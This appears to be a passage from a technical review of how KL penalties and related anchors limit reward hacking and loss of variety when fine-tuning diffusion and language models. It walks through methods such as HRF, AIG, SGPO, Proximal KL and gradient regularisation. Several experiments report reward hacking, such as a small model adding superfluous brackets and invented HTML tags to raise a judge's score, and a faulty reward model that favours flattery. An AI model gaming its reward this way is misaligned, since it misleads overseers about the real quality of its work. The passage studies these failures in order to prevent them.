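Sclocchi and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a mathematical model where a class generates large parts, which generate smaller ones, and so on down a tree. When the tree is deep, the chance of recovering the class falls abruptly at one noise level, while the chance of recovering the smallest parts changes smoothly. A penalty at high noise levels would therefore mainly protect the subject and layout, but also some detail.

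Later measurements also found a sharp transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) started from 344 pictures, regenerated each one 128 times, and placed the transition at 60% to 70% of the noising process. That position can shift with the noise schedule, since time is only a label for the noise level. That work shares material with *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), so the two are not independent confirmations.

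Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, provide separate evidence based on spatial frequency, which is low for broad shapes and high for fine texture. Pictures have more power at low frequencies, roughly $P(\omega)\propto\omega^{-\beta}$, whereas noise has equal power at all of them. In a mixture with noise proportion $\sigma$, a pattern of frequency $\omega$ becomes as strong as the noise when

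$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}=\sqrt{P(\omega)}.$$

For the latents of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the measured value was $\beta\approx1.29$. With this value, if one pattern emerges at $\sigma=0.5$, a pattern with eight times its frequency emerges only at $\sigma=0.21$.

The same ratio predicts how much a small change to the starting noise affects the finished picture. The change shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ until its frequency emerges, then grows in proportion to $1-\sigma$. It ends at $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ times its original size, where $\sigma$ is the value at emergence. In the example, the low-frequency change keeps its full size and the high-frequency change ends at 0.26 times its original size. The derivation assumes that frequencies are independent and emerge instantly. When Ye, Duan and colleagues made equally large changes in eight frequency bands of SDXL's starting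 noise, the average effect over 100 prompts fell steadily as the frequency rose, as predicted.

### Holding the layout while the detail changes

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) attribute the loss of variety to training at the noisiest steps. They began generating images with a fine-tuned model and switched to the original model partway through. Switching at the midpoint or later made little difference, so most of the effect of fine-tuning came from the early steps.

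Their method, Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning or HRF, therefore starts training later in the process:

1. Generate a picture and add noise to it up to an intermediate level.
2. Denoise that noisy picture several times, with fresh randomness each time, so that the results mostly share a layout but differ in detail.
3. Score the finished pictures and train only the steps after the intermediate level.

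The standard version draws its starting point from steps 8–12, 18–22 or 28–32 of the 40 denoising steps, numbered from the noisiest. A second version, HRF-D, chooses the starting point with the largest gain in reward after subtracting a penalty for distance from the original picture.

Barceló and colleagues fine-tuned a face generator and compared both versions with DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method that HRF modifies. The table shows two of their three rewards, a predicted aesthetic score and the size of the compressed image file. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains.

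| Model | Aesthetic score | Diversity | File size | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.11 | 10.34 | 17.26 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 | 21.59 | 8.63 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 | 23.81 | 9.84 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 | 38.77 | 10.30 |

HRF achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in aesthetic score, so it may have stayed diverse because it learned so little. HRF-D provides stronger evidence, with 68% of DDPO's gain and 13% of its loss in diversity, though its learning rate on this task was 30 times DDPO's. On the reward for large files, HRF and HRF-D beat DDPO on both reward and diversity. On the reward for small files, all three methods raised diversity above the original model's. Training worked better from less noisy steps for the aesthetic reward and from noisier steps for both file-size rewards.

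Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also protect the layout, but they do it after training. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance or AIG, combines the scores of the original and fine-tuned models at each step of generation:

$$s_{\text{mix}}(x_t,t)=\gamma(t)\,s_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,s_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t).$$

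The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished picture, so the original model guides the early steps and the fine-tuned model guides the late ones. Averaging the two models' scores with this weight corresponds to taking a weighted geometric mean of their noisy distributions. Asadi's procedure for hierarchical relative entropy uses the same operation to pull coarse features back towards the reference, but AIG is not guaranteed to solve that penalised objective.

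Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, fine-tuned to raise either PickScore or HPSv2, another predictor of human preference. They plotted reward against several measures of diversity. AIG had the best trade-off between the two with PickScore, and a smaller advantage with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG's pictures to the unpenalised model's for both diversity and quality.

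The curves also include models trained with a KL penalty at eight strengths, and AIG outperformed them. However, Jena and colleagues trained through only the last denoising step and restricted the penalty to that step too, so the penalty seems to have corrected only the step that determines the finest detail. Its poor results suggest that a late anchor does little for variety in layout, but they don't show how an anchor on every step would have performed.

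AIG relies on the original model's layouts being close to those of pictures with a high reward. Jena and colleagues think this usually holds for changes of style but may fail when the reward concerns the number of objects or their positions. They saw a large improvement in quality but little in how well pictures matched their prompts. For a reward such as GenEval, the layout often has to change.

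### Holding the detail

The opposite argument is that the layout is almost fixed by the late steps, so training them can raise the reward further only by adjusting details, where it is likely to exploit the reward model's errors. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) accept this argument in *Do Less, Achieve More*, but they also exclude the earliest steps, because the final reward is a poor measure of what those steps contributed. Their method, AdaScope, trains only a middle interval. At each step, it predicts the finished picture and scores it. Training starts once the prediction's match to the prompt changes at a steady rate and stops once the reward's gains level off. On average, the interval ran from about step 5 to step 32.

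The experiments added AdaScope to four reinforcement-learning methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table compares the diversity of images from models that had reached the same reward. Diversity is measured by LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images.

| Method | PickScore 22, all steps | PickScore 22, interval | Aesthetic 7, all steps | Aesthetic 7, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.624 | 0.679 | 0.581 | 0.672 |
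| DPOK | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| D3PO | 0.599 | 0.647 | 0.620 | 0.665 |
| TDPO | 0.529 | 0.624 | 0.412 | 0.604 |

Diversity rose in all eight comparisons. DPOK already includes Fan and colleagues' KL penalty on each step, so restricting the interval helped even with an anchor in place, though only slightly at a PickScore of 22. The comparisons can't show whether the gain came from skipping the early steps or the late ones. The models also needed less training. With DDPO, AdaScope reached a PickScore of 22 in 5.4 hours instead of 13.2, or about 122 batches instead of 174. The smaller number of updates may itself have preserved more of the original variety.

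Stage-guided per-step optimisation, or SGPO, goes further and penalises changes at the late steps. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, divide generation into three stages, each with its own objective. The early steps earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise. The middle steps earn the preference reward, plus a bonus for exploring when the match to the prompt is improving. The late steps earn no preference reward, only the penalty

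$$-\tfrac12\big\|\hat x_0(x_t)-x_0^{\text{pre}}\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_0(x_t)$ is the finished picture predicted at step $t$ and $x_0^{\text{pre}}$ is the original model's picture for the same prompt. The definition does not require both pictures to start from the same noise. If they start from different noise, their layouts may differ, and the penalty would then pull on layout as well as detail.

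At aesthetic scores close to 6, SGPO had an LPIPS diversity of 0.653, compared with 0.643 for DPOK, 0.601 for DDPO and 0.646 for the original model. Its Fréchet inception distance was 49, compared with 63 for DPOK and 95 for DDPO.

Spectral Evolution Search (SES) fixes the high frequencies of the starting noise and searches over the low ones, without training the generator. It separates the frequencies with a wavelet transform, which leaves 1/256 of the numbers to search at the default setting. In each round, it tries ten candidates, scores the finished images, and moves the search towards the five best found so far.

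With 200 scored pictures per search, SES raised SDXL's average aesthetic score from 5.22 to 6.55, while choosing the best of 200 random pictures gave 6.35. In a separate comparison of search spaces, searching low frequencies gave 6.49, all frequencies 5.96, high frequencies 5.84, and a random set of directions the same size as the low-frequency space 5.66. Ye, Duan and colleagues also plot aesthetic score against LPIPS diversity and find that SES has a better trade-off between them than competing searches.

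They argue that fixing the high frequencies of the starting noise prevents a search from finding subtle artefacts that the reward model wrongly scores highly. But the picture's fine detail can still change, because the network also generates textures to suit the layout it has formed. Leaving the network unchanged provides a different protection, because SES can then select only pictures that the original model could already produce.

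### Restricting change and penalising it

These methods differ in how they hold a scale steady as well as in which scale they choose.

| Method | Subject and layout | Texture and detail | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | Held at the earliest steps | Free | Limits which steps to train |
| AIG | Held | Free | Replaces the fine-tuned model at early steps |
| AdaScope | Held at the earliest steps | Held at the last steps | Limits which steps to train |
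| SGPO | Free in the middle steps | Held | Penalises deviation at late steps |
| SES | Free | Partly held | Limits which noise to search |

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a strict restriction. If a developer used the original model for every step down to some noise level and the fine-tuned model after that, the noisy pictures at the switch would have exactly the original distribution, however strong the reward. If those pictures already determined which way a zebra faced, left-facing and right-facing zebras would keep their original proportions. AIG approximates this arrangement with a gradual transition instead of a switch.

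Limiting which steps to train is a weaker restriction, because every step uses the same network weights. Training on late steps can therefore change what the network does at early ones, and no penalty applies to that change. In Jena and colleagues' study, for example, training computed gradients through only the last step, but the fine-tuned SDXL still lost its variety of poses and backgrounds when asked for an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn. HRF and AdaScope kept more variety than the methods they modified, but their design doesn't guarantee it.

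### Which scale to protect

The two sides mostly try to prevent different failures. Barceló and colleagues and Jena and colleagues want to keep pictures from all having the same composition, which is a coarse change. SGPO and SES are meant to prevent unnatural detail, like the noise textures that Ye, Zheng and colleagues saw when they trained a video generator with a uniform anchor.

Reward hacking and loss of variety can each occur at coarse or fine scales, so a method that protects only one scale leaves the other open to both. The low-frequency search in SES raised the aesthetic score by more than a point, which shows that a reward model can respond strongly to composition, and a faulty one could reward the wrong composition. The large captions that dominated Flow-GRPO's pictures were a coarse form of reward hacking. A model can also lose variety at the fine scale by giving every picture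 the same colours and finish, even if the layouts still differ.

An anchor could cover both coarse and fine detail by giving each noise level its own weight. The exact weights in the integral over noise levels penalize equal amounts of divergence equally at every scale. An anchor could raise these weights at high noise, following the advice of Jena and colleagues, or at low noise, following that of SGPO. Either change would make the penalty a less accurate measure of the divergence between finished pictures, as Passaro and colleagues warn.

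A direct test of these options would train the same model on the same reward several times, changing only how the penalty's weight is distributed over noise levels or spatial frequencies, and then compare variety and fine artefacts at equal reward. We found no published experiment that does this. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which a single coefficient multiplies the KL divergence at every step.

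Yan, Peng and colleagues came closest to such a test when they switched SGPO's objectives on and off while training for PickScore. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the Inception score reflects quality and variety.

| Objectives in use | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Inception score | Hours to PickScore 22.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 5.732 | 0.239 | 22.61 | 8.95 |
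| Middle and late | 5.730 | 0.244 | 22.19 | 7.69 |
| Early and middle | 5.765 | 0.241 | 23.49 | 6.81 |
| All three | 5.808 | 0.244 | 23.92 | 6.59 |

Adding the late penalty improved the match to the prompt both with and without the early objective, and it shortened training. Its effect on the Inception score was small and inconsistent. The score fell by 0.42 without the early objective and rose by 0.43 with it. No version applied the same penalty to the early steps, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the penalty works better on the late steps. If the versions without the penalty trained the late steps on the preference reward, then adding the penalty also meant removing that reward, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

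The starting noise would be a simpler place to run the missing test. When a method learns a Gaussian distribution with independent wavelet coefficients, as SES does, the KL divergence from standard noise is a sum with one term per coefficient,

$$\frac12\sum_i\big(m_i^2+s_i^2-1-\ln s_i^2\big),$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coefficient $i$. A developer could then give each frequency band its own weight. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested a KL penalty on learned starting noise, but with one weight for all frequencies, set to 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. A small weight produced a higher final ImageReward and steadier training than no penalty, while too large a weight kept the noise from reaching regions with a high reward.

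## Language-model experiments on token-level and sequence-level penalties

A token-level penalty and a sequence-level penalty can have the same value and still result in different language models, because training follows the penalty's gradient and common training code computes only part of it. Developers also differ in whether they sum or average the penalty over a response, which model's responses they use, and whether they weight every token equally.

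### Charging a token for the divergence it leads to

Suppose a reference model opens its feedback on an essay with "Wow" 10% of the time and "The" 90% of the time. After "Wow", it writes "absolute" 10% of the time, and after "Wow absolute", it writes "genius" 10% of the time. A fine-tuned version opens with "Wow" just as often but then always writes "absolute genius". After "The", the two models assign the same probability to every continuation.

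The log-ratio of a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the reference model. The penalty for each token can include only its own log-ratio, or also the log-ratios of the tokens that follow it.

| Token | Own log-ratio | Own and later log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Wow | 0 | 4.61 |
| absolute | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| genius | 2.30 | 2.30 |

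Now suppose the reward is 1 for "Wow absolute genius" and 0 for any response that begins with "The", and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.3. If each token's credit is reduced only by its own penalty, "Wow" gets credit for the whole reward, and training makes it more likely. If the credit for "Wow" is also reduced by the penalties on the tokens that follow, it is 1 − 0.3 × 4.61, or −0.38. That is less than the credit of 0 for "The", so training makes "Wow" less likely.

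Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the full gradient:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\ell_s$ is the log-ratio of token $s$. Earlier log-ratios drop out because a later choice cannot affect them. Many token-level losses keep only the term $s=t$ and therefore omit the cost of the situations that a token leads to.

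Reinforcement learning can include the later penalties automatically. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, treat the penalty as a small negative reward at every token, and the algorithm adds up these rewards over the rest of the response. They note that the sum equals the penalty on the complete response only if the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 per token, the penalty for "Wow" would fall from 4.61 to 1.73.

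### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from the tokens that the model happened to produce. For a sampled token, let $r$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model. Three estimators are common:

$$K_1=-\ln r,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad K_3=r-1-\ln r.$$

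$K_1$ averages to the reverse KL divergence, although single values can be negative. $K_3$ adds $r-1$ to $K_1$. This term averages to zero, so $K_3$ has the same average as $K_1$, but its values are never negative and usually vary less. The average of $K_2$ is different, but close to the KL divergence when the models are similar.

Suppose one token determines whether a reply is flattering, and fine-tuning has raised the share of flattering replies from 1% to 50%. The true divergence is 1.61.

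| Estimator | Value for flattery | Value for other replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| $K_2$ | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| $K_3$ | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

The penalty estimate can go into either the reward or the loss. In the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number and subtracts it, so tokens with a high penalty become less likely. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually works this way. In the loss, the code differentiates the estimate itself. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, made this placement common.

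An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give an inaccurate gradient. The model affects the divergence both through the probabilities in the formula and through how often it produces each token, and each placement captures only one of these. The next table gives the average slope in the flattery example with respect to the logit, the raw score that the network converts into the probability of flattery. A positive slope makes flattery less likely.

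| Estimator and placement | Slope | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 1.15 | Reverse KL |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Nothing |
| $K_2$ in the loss | 1.15 | Reverse KL |
| $K_3$ in the reward | 0.66 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.49 | Forward KL |

The gradient of $K_1$ is zero on average, so putting $K_1$ in the loss adds noise without anchoring the model to its base. $K_2$ is the least accurate estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is exact for a single choice when it is used in the loss.

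Putting $K_3$ in the reward can encourage collapse, because it subtracts a forward KL divergence from the penalty, and that divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of giving a reply approaches zero. Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies half the time and the fine-tuned model gives one of them 99% of the time. The penalty's correct slope, 0.05, would pull the model back towards an even split. With $K_3$ in the reward, the slope is −0.44, which pushes the model further towards the favoured reply.

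Putting $K_3$ in the loss does restrain the model, but leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice, this optimum is the forward-KL solution, which has the same form as the solution given earlier for DDRL's experiment code. The following table compares it with the reverse-KL solution, using the earlier example of a faulty reward model that rewards only flattery.

| $\beta$ | Optimal flattery, $K_1$ in the reward | Optimal flattery, $K_3$ in the loss |
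|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

Putting $K_3$ in the loss permits more flattery at the two higher coefficients and preserves more of the other replies at the lowest. Two developers who report the same $\beta$ may therefore have trained with quite different anchors.

### Experiments on the estimators

Tang and Munos first tested these gradients on a choice among 100 options, where they could compute the right answer. Differentiating $K_1$ let the divergence from the reference grow as the parameters drifted. When they added a reward, differentiating $K_3$ led to the forward-KL solution instead of the intended one.

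With a real language model, the error mattered only when the divergence was large. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems and plotted its reward against its divergence from the original model. $K_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves, and they suggest this is because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are close. $K_1$ in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence.

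Another experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. Putting $K_3$ in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and also accounting for each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens reduced it faster. Reducing the noise in the gradient estimate sped this up further, for example by dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

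Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared placing $K_1$ and $K_3$ in the reward or in the loss, using mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. $K_1$ in the loss made some Qwen runs and most Llama runs unstable. $K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of $\beta$. They attribute the collapse to the bias and variance of the gradient. The push away from an even split in the example above is one form that bias can take.

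The other two placements trained stably, and $K_1$ in the reward produced more accurate models than $K_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences.

$K_1$ in the reward uses reverse KL and penalizes tokens for later divergence, while $K_3$ in the loss uses forward KL and penalizes each token only for its own divergence. Because both differences are present at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Lower coefficients gave higher accuracy with both placements, which is unsurprising when a reliable answer checker provides the reward, leaving little reward hacking for an anchor to prevent.

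The penalty was more useful when the training responses came from an older copy of the model. Large training runs often work this way so that some computers can generate responses while others update the weights. On the number puzzle Countdown, with $\beta=0.005$, Shah and colleagues found that the same two placements stabilized training, which was unstable without a penalty.

### Future costs with responses from an older model

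If a gradient is meant to average over the current model's own samples, responses from an older copy come from the wrong distribution. An importance weight corrects for this by multiplying each update by the sample's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. For a complete response, the weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000, and a few responses can dominate the update. Using only the current token's ratio avoids this but generally biases the gradient.

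Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, prove that the token-level weight can still lead to the right solution if each token also pays for all later log-ratios. At the optimum of the penalised objective, every response with reward $R$ satisfies $R-\beta\sum_j\ell_j=\beta\ln Z$. Moving the tokens before position $i$ to the right gives

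$$R-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\ell_j=\beta\ln Z+\beta\sum_{j<i}\ell_j.$$

The left side is the credit that token $i$ receives. The right side depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so at the optimum every possible choice of token $i$ receives equal credit, and training does not push their probabilities up or down. This remains true when an older copy of the model generated the rest of the response. If each token were penalized only for its own log-ratio, its credit would generally still depend on the later tokens.

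The theorem states that the expected update is zero at the optimum and nowhere else. It assumes that the older copy sometimes visits every relevant situation and that the model can adjust its choice in each situation independently. Bai and colleagues also prove that training converges to this point, but only for an idealised model that has separate parameters for every situation and follows the exact expected update in continuous time. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover a Transformer, which shares its parameters across situations and learns from samples.

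The practical method, Proximal KL, limits each token's log-ratio to between −0.05 and 0.05 before adding it to the penalty, and sometimes counts only a fixed number of later tokens. The baseline was a version of GRPO with no KL penalty that ignored some updates once a token's probability had changed by more than 20%. Proximal KL was more accurate in all seven comparisons involving older or reused responses, by up to 2.58 percentage points across eight mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, which scored 34.0% before training.

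| Age of responses, in model versions | GRPO | Proximal KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| 16 | 46.1% | 48.4% |

The two methods had similar accuracy when fresh responses were used only once. Bai and colleagues chose Proximal KL's settings by hand after seeing early results and changed them between some comparisons, so part of its small advantage may come from tuning.

The comparison with GRPO also doesn't isolate the effect of future penalties. A better test varied how many tokens the penalty covered. One model's penalty covered only the current token, with $\beta=4.80$, and another's covered 64 tokens, with $\beta=0.075$, which kept the product of $\beta$ and the number of tokens the same. The 64-token version improved faster on a set of 30 competition problems. Intermediate windows also outperformed penalizing the entire rest of the response. Summing over more tokens measures the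 penalty more completely, but Bai and colleagues found that the sum varied more between responses to the same prompt.

They also tried replacing each token's importance weight with the geometric mean of the weights over the response, and removing the weights. Both changes substantially reduced accuracy on held-out problems. All three versions penalized future divergence in the same way, so the result is evidence for correcting old samples token by token, but it doesn't compare a token-level anchor with a sequence-level one.

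Limiting each log-ratio changes which kinds of drift are penalized most. Without the limit, the model that reverses a yes-or-no answer incurs a penalty of 4.50 nats, and the one that shifts its choice between synonyms to 57% incurs 5 nats over 500 tokens. With the 0.05 limit and a fixed reference, the average penalty would be 0.05 nats for the reversed answer and 3.5 nats for the change of style. The penalty would then depend mostly on how many tokens had changed and very little on how much each had changed.

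Bai and colleagues avoid most of this problem by replacing the reference with the current model every few updates, so token probabilities seldom change much between replacements. As with GARDO's resets, each replacement removes earlier drift from the penalty. The penalty therefore steadies training but doesn't keep the model close to where it began.

### Different targets for tokens and whole responses

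The two levels can also aim at different models. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, develops a response-level and a token-level version of the same method, both anchored to the copy that generated the responses. In each version, the target $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{old}}}=\text{signal}-\text{constant},$$

and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides.

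At the response level, the signal is the reward, and the constant depends on the prompt and the old copy. Estimating the constant requires several responses to the same prompt or information from another source. At the token level, the signal is the token's advantage, which is how much the token raises the expected reward if the old copy completes the response. During training, a KL divergence between two next-token distributions can then replace the constant, so one response per prompt is enough.

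Suppose the old copy attempts a full proof half the time and gives a partial answer otherwise. An attempted proof succeeds 10% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, while a partial answer always earns 0.1. With $\beta=0.2$ and one token for each decision, the targets are as follows.

| Model | Attempts a proof | Attempts that succeed | Expected reward | Divergence from old copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
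| Old copy | 50% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Token-level target | 50% | 94% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Response-level target | 91% | 94% | 0.86 | 2.15 |

The token-level target leaves the first choice unchanged because both options were worth 0.1 under the old copy, and it doesn't account for the fact that proofs are about to become more successful. The response-level target accounts for both the later gain and the penalty for achieving it. If the token-level method repeated the step from its new model, it would attempt a proof more than 98% of the time, so the methods differ in how quickly behaviour changes as well as where it ends up. Zhang gives proofs and leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

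### Length bias

Averaging a penalty over tokens can make it much weaker than summing it. If every response has 1,000 tokens, averaging with $\beta=0.1$ is equivalent to summing with $\beta=0.0001$. When lengths vary, averaging also encourages padding during training, as in the earlier "Wow genius" example, while summing encourages shorter responses. For example, if continuing a response means another 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each, a penalty that includes future tokens adds 10 nats to the penalty for continuing, which favors stopping.

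At its optimum, the summed penalty favours neither short nor long responses, because responses with equal reward keep their original relative probabilities. A 1,000-token response can therefore change by the same total amount as a 100-token response, so on average it can change only a tenth as much per token.

Summed log-ratios create a different length bias in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO adds up the log-ratios in each response and increases the difference between the preferred response's total and the rejected one's. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, raising every token's log-ratio by 0.01 increases the difference by 3, solely because the preferred response is longer. When people tend to prefer longer answers, training can partly fit their choices through length instead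 of content.

Zhang's response-level method keeps the full summed log-ratio inside the squared error and divides the squared error by the number of tokens. This leaves the target unchanged, but an equally large error counts ten times as much in a 100-token response as in a 1,000-token one. Dividing the log-ratio itself by length would change the target. Of two responses with the same above-average reward, the one ten times as long would have a target log-ratio ten times as large.

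### Masks on individual tokens

Some methods anchor certain tokens more firmly than others. In 2024, Token-level DPO, or TDPO, added a KL term at each token to a DPO-style loss. Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, argued that only some tokens determine whether people prefer a response, so the rest should have more freedom. They multiplied the penalty at each token by a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. The optimal probability of a token then becomes

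$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(x,y_{\le t})}{\beta m}\Big),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest.

A mask value of 0.1 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. If the mask covered the token that decides the kind of reply, it would raise the optimal share of flattery in the earlier example from 2.7% to 99.6% at $\beta=1$. The benefit of a mask therefore depends on which tokens it covers.

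Christopoulou and colleagues either computed the mask from the reference model's activations or trained a small network to produce a mask with many zeros. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred response in each training pair. At moderate divergence from the reference model, the activation-based mask achieved higher rewards than DPO. The learned masks let models drift much further than the other methods did, but didn't achieve a higher reward than the activation-based mask. Across several other tasks, the largest gain on reasoning tests was 2 percentage points.

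A learned mask can weaken the anchor where a developer needs it. The network learns the mask by minimising the preference loss, which doesn't distinguish useful drift from harmful drift. The KL term in that loss also subtracts the masked divergence along the rejected response from that along the preferred one, so drift that is equally large along both isn't penalised.

Later methods have used fixed rules instead. For example, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* uses certainty weights, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* excludes answer tokens from both the penalty and the reward. If only the penalty were removed, the reward could still change those tokens.

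### Penalising sharp solutions instead of drift

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, question whether a penalty needs to measure drift at all. They argue that the errors of a reward model often form narrow peaks, where a slight change to a response greatly alters its score but hardly affects its true quality. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

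$$J(\pi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected training reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward.

To apply the method, the training code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference as a correction. In one experiment, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly with them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that text doesn't fit these assumptions well, so the case for language models depends on experiments.

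The experiments compared the method with a KL penalty on small Qwen2.5 models, using the best strength for each. The first test used a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the final responses against reference answers. The other tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and either a rule or another language model checked the answers during training.

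| Test | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Win rate, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Win rate, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy, model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
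| GSM8K accuracy, model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the results don't show a hack that the KL penalty failed to prevent. The clearest hack occurred without a penalty, when the 0.5B model learned to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags that raised the judge's score while accuracy fell. Ackermann and colleagues report that the KL penalty also prevented excessive hacking of the judge, though it left the model less accurate. With the KL penalty, the 0.5B model reached 24.2% accuracy when rewarded by the judge and 44.2% when rewarded by the rule. Milder exploitation of the judge could explain part of that gap, but so could a less informative reward.

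The rule-based reward also had a weakness, because it gave credit for correct formatting. Without a penalty, the 0.5B model favoured formatting over accuracy. Gradient regularisation reduced this tendency but made formatting slightly worse. The KL penalty produced an even less accurate model than no penalty, which is more consistent with the penalty restricting useful learning than with it failing to prevent a particular exploit.

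Ackermann and colleagues also offer an explanation for why it helps to replace the reference with the current model at intervals. If each round reached its exact optimum, $i$ rounds would give

$$\pi_i(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{i\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

the same model as a single round with the coefficient $\beta/i$. Resetting the reference would then be only a roundabout way to weaken the anchor. But when they trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, no fixed coefficient matched the resets. The share of summaries that a larger reward model preferred to the human-written ones rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with resets. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 82.5% with a fixed reference and 82.0% with resets, so the benefit is not universal.

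In the Pythia run, the gradient, the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's error decreased after the reward had levelled off within each round. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets help by giving training time to find flatter solutions. The pattern supports this explanation, but all three quantities could fall together for another reason.

Gradient regularisation does not limit how far a model moves from its reference, and a flat solution can still be wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. It also does not preserve variety in the model's responses. If a model gives the same response every time, all its samples earn the same reward, so the estimated gradient and the penalty are both zero. The model that learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem under majority voting had almost reached this state, so a gradient penalty would have done little to move it out.

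## Fine-tuning experiments on anchoring outputs or hidden states

An anchor can compare two language models' outputs, as in the experiments so far, or their hidden states. Researchers have used hidden-state anchors mainly to preserve knowledge and abilities, with some success. But in a direct comparison on emergent misalignment, only the output anchor had much effect.

### Two measures of the same change

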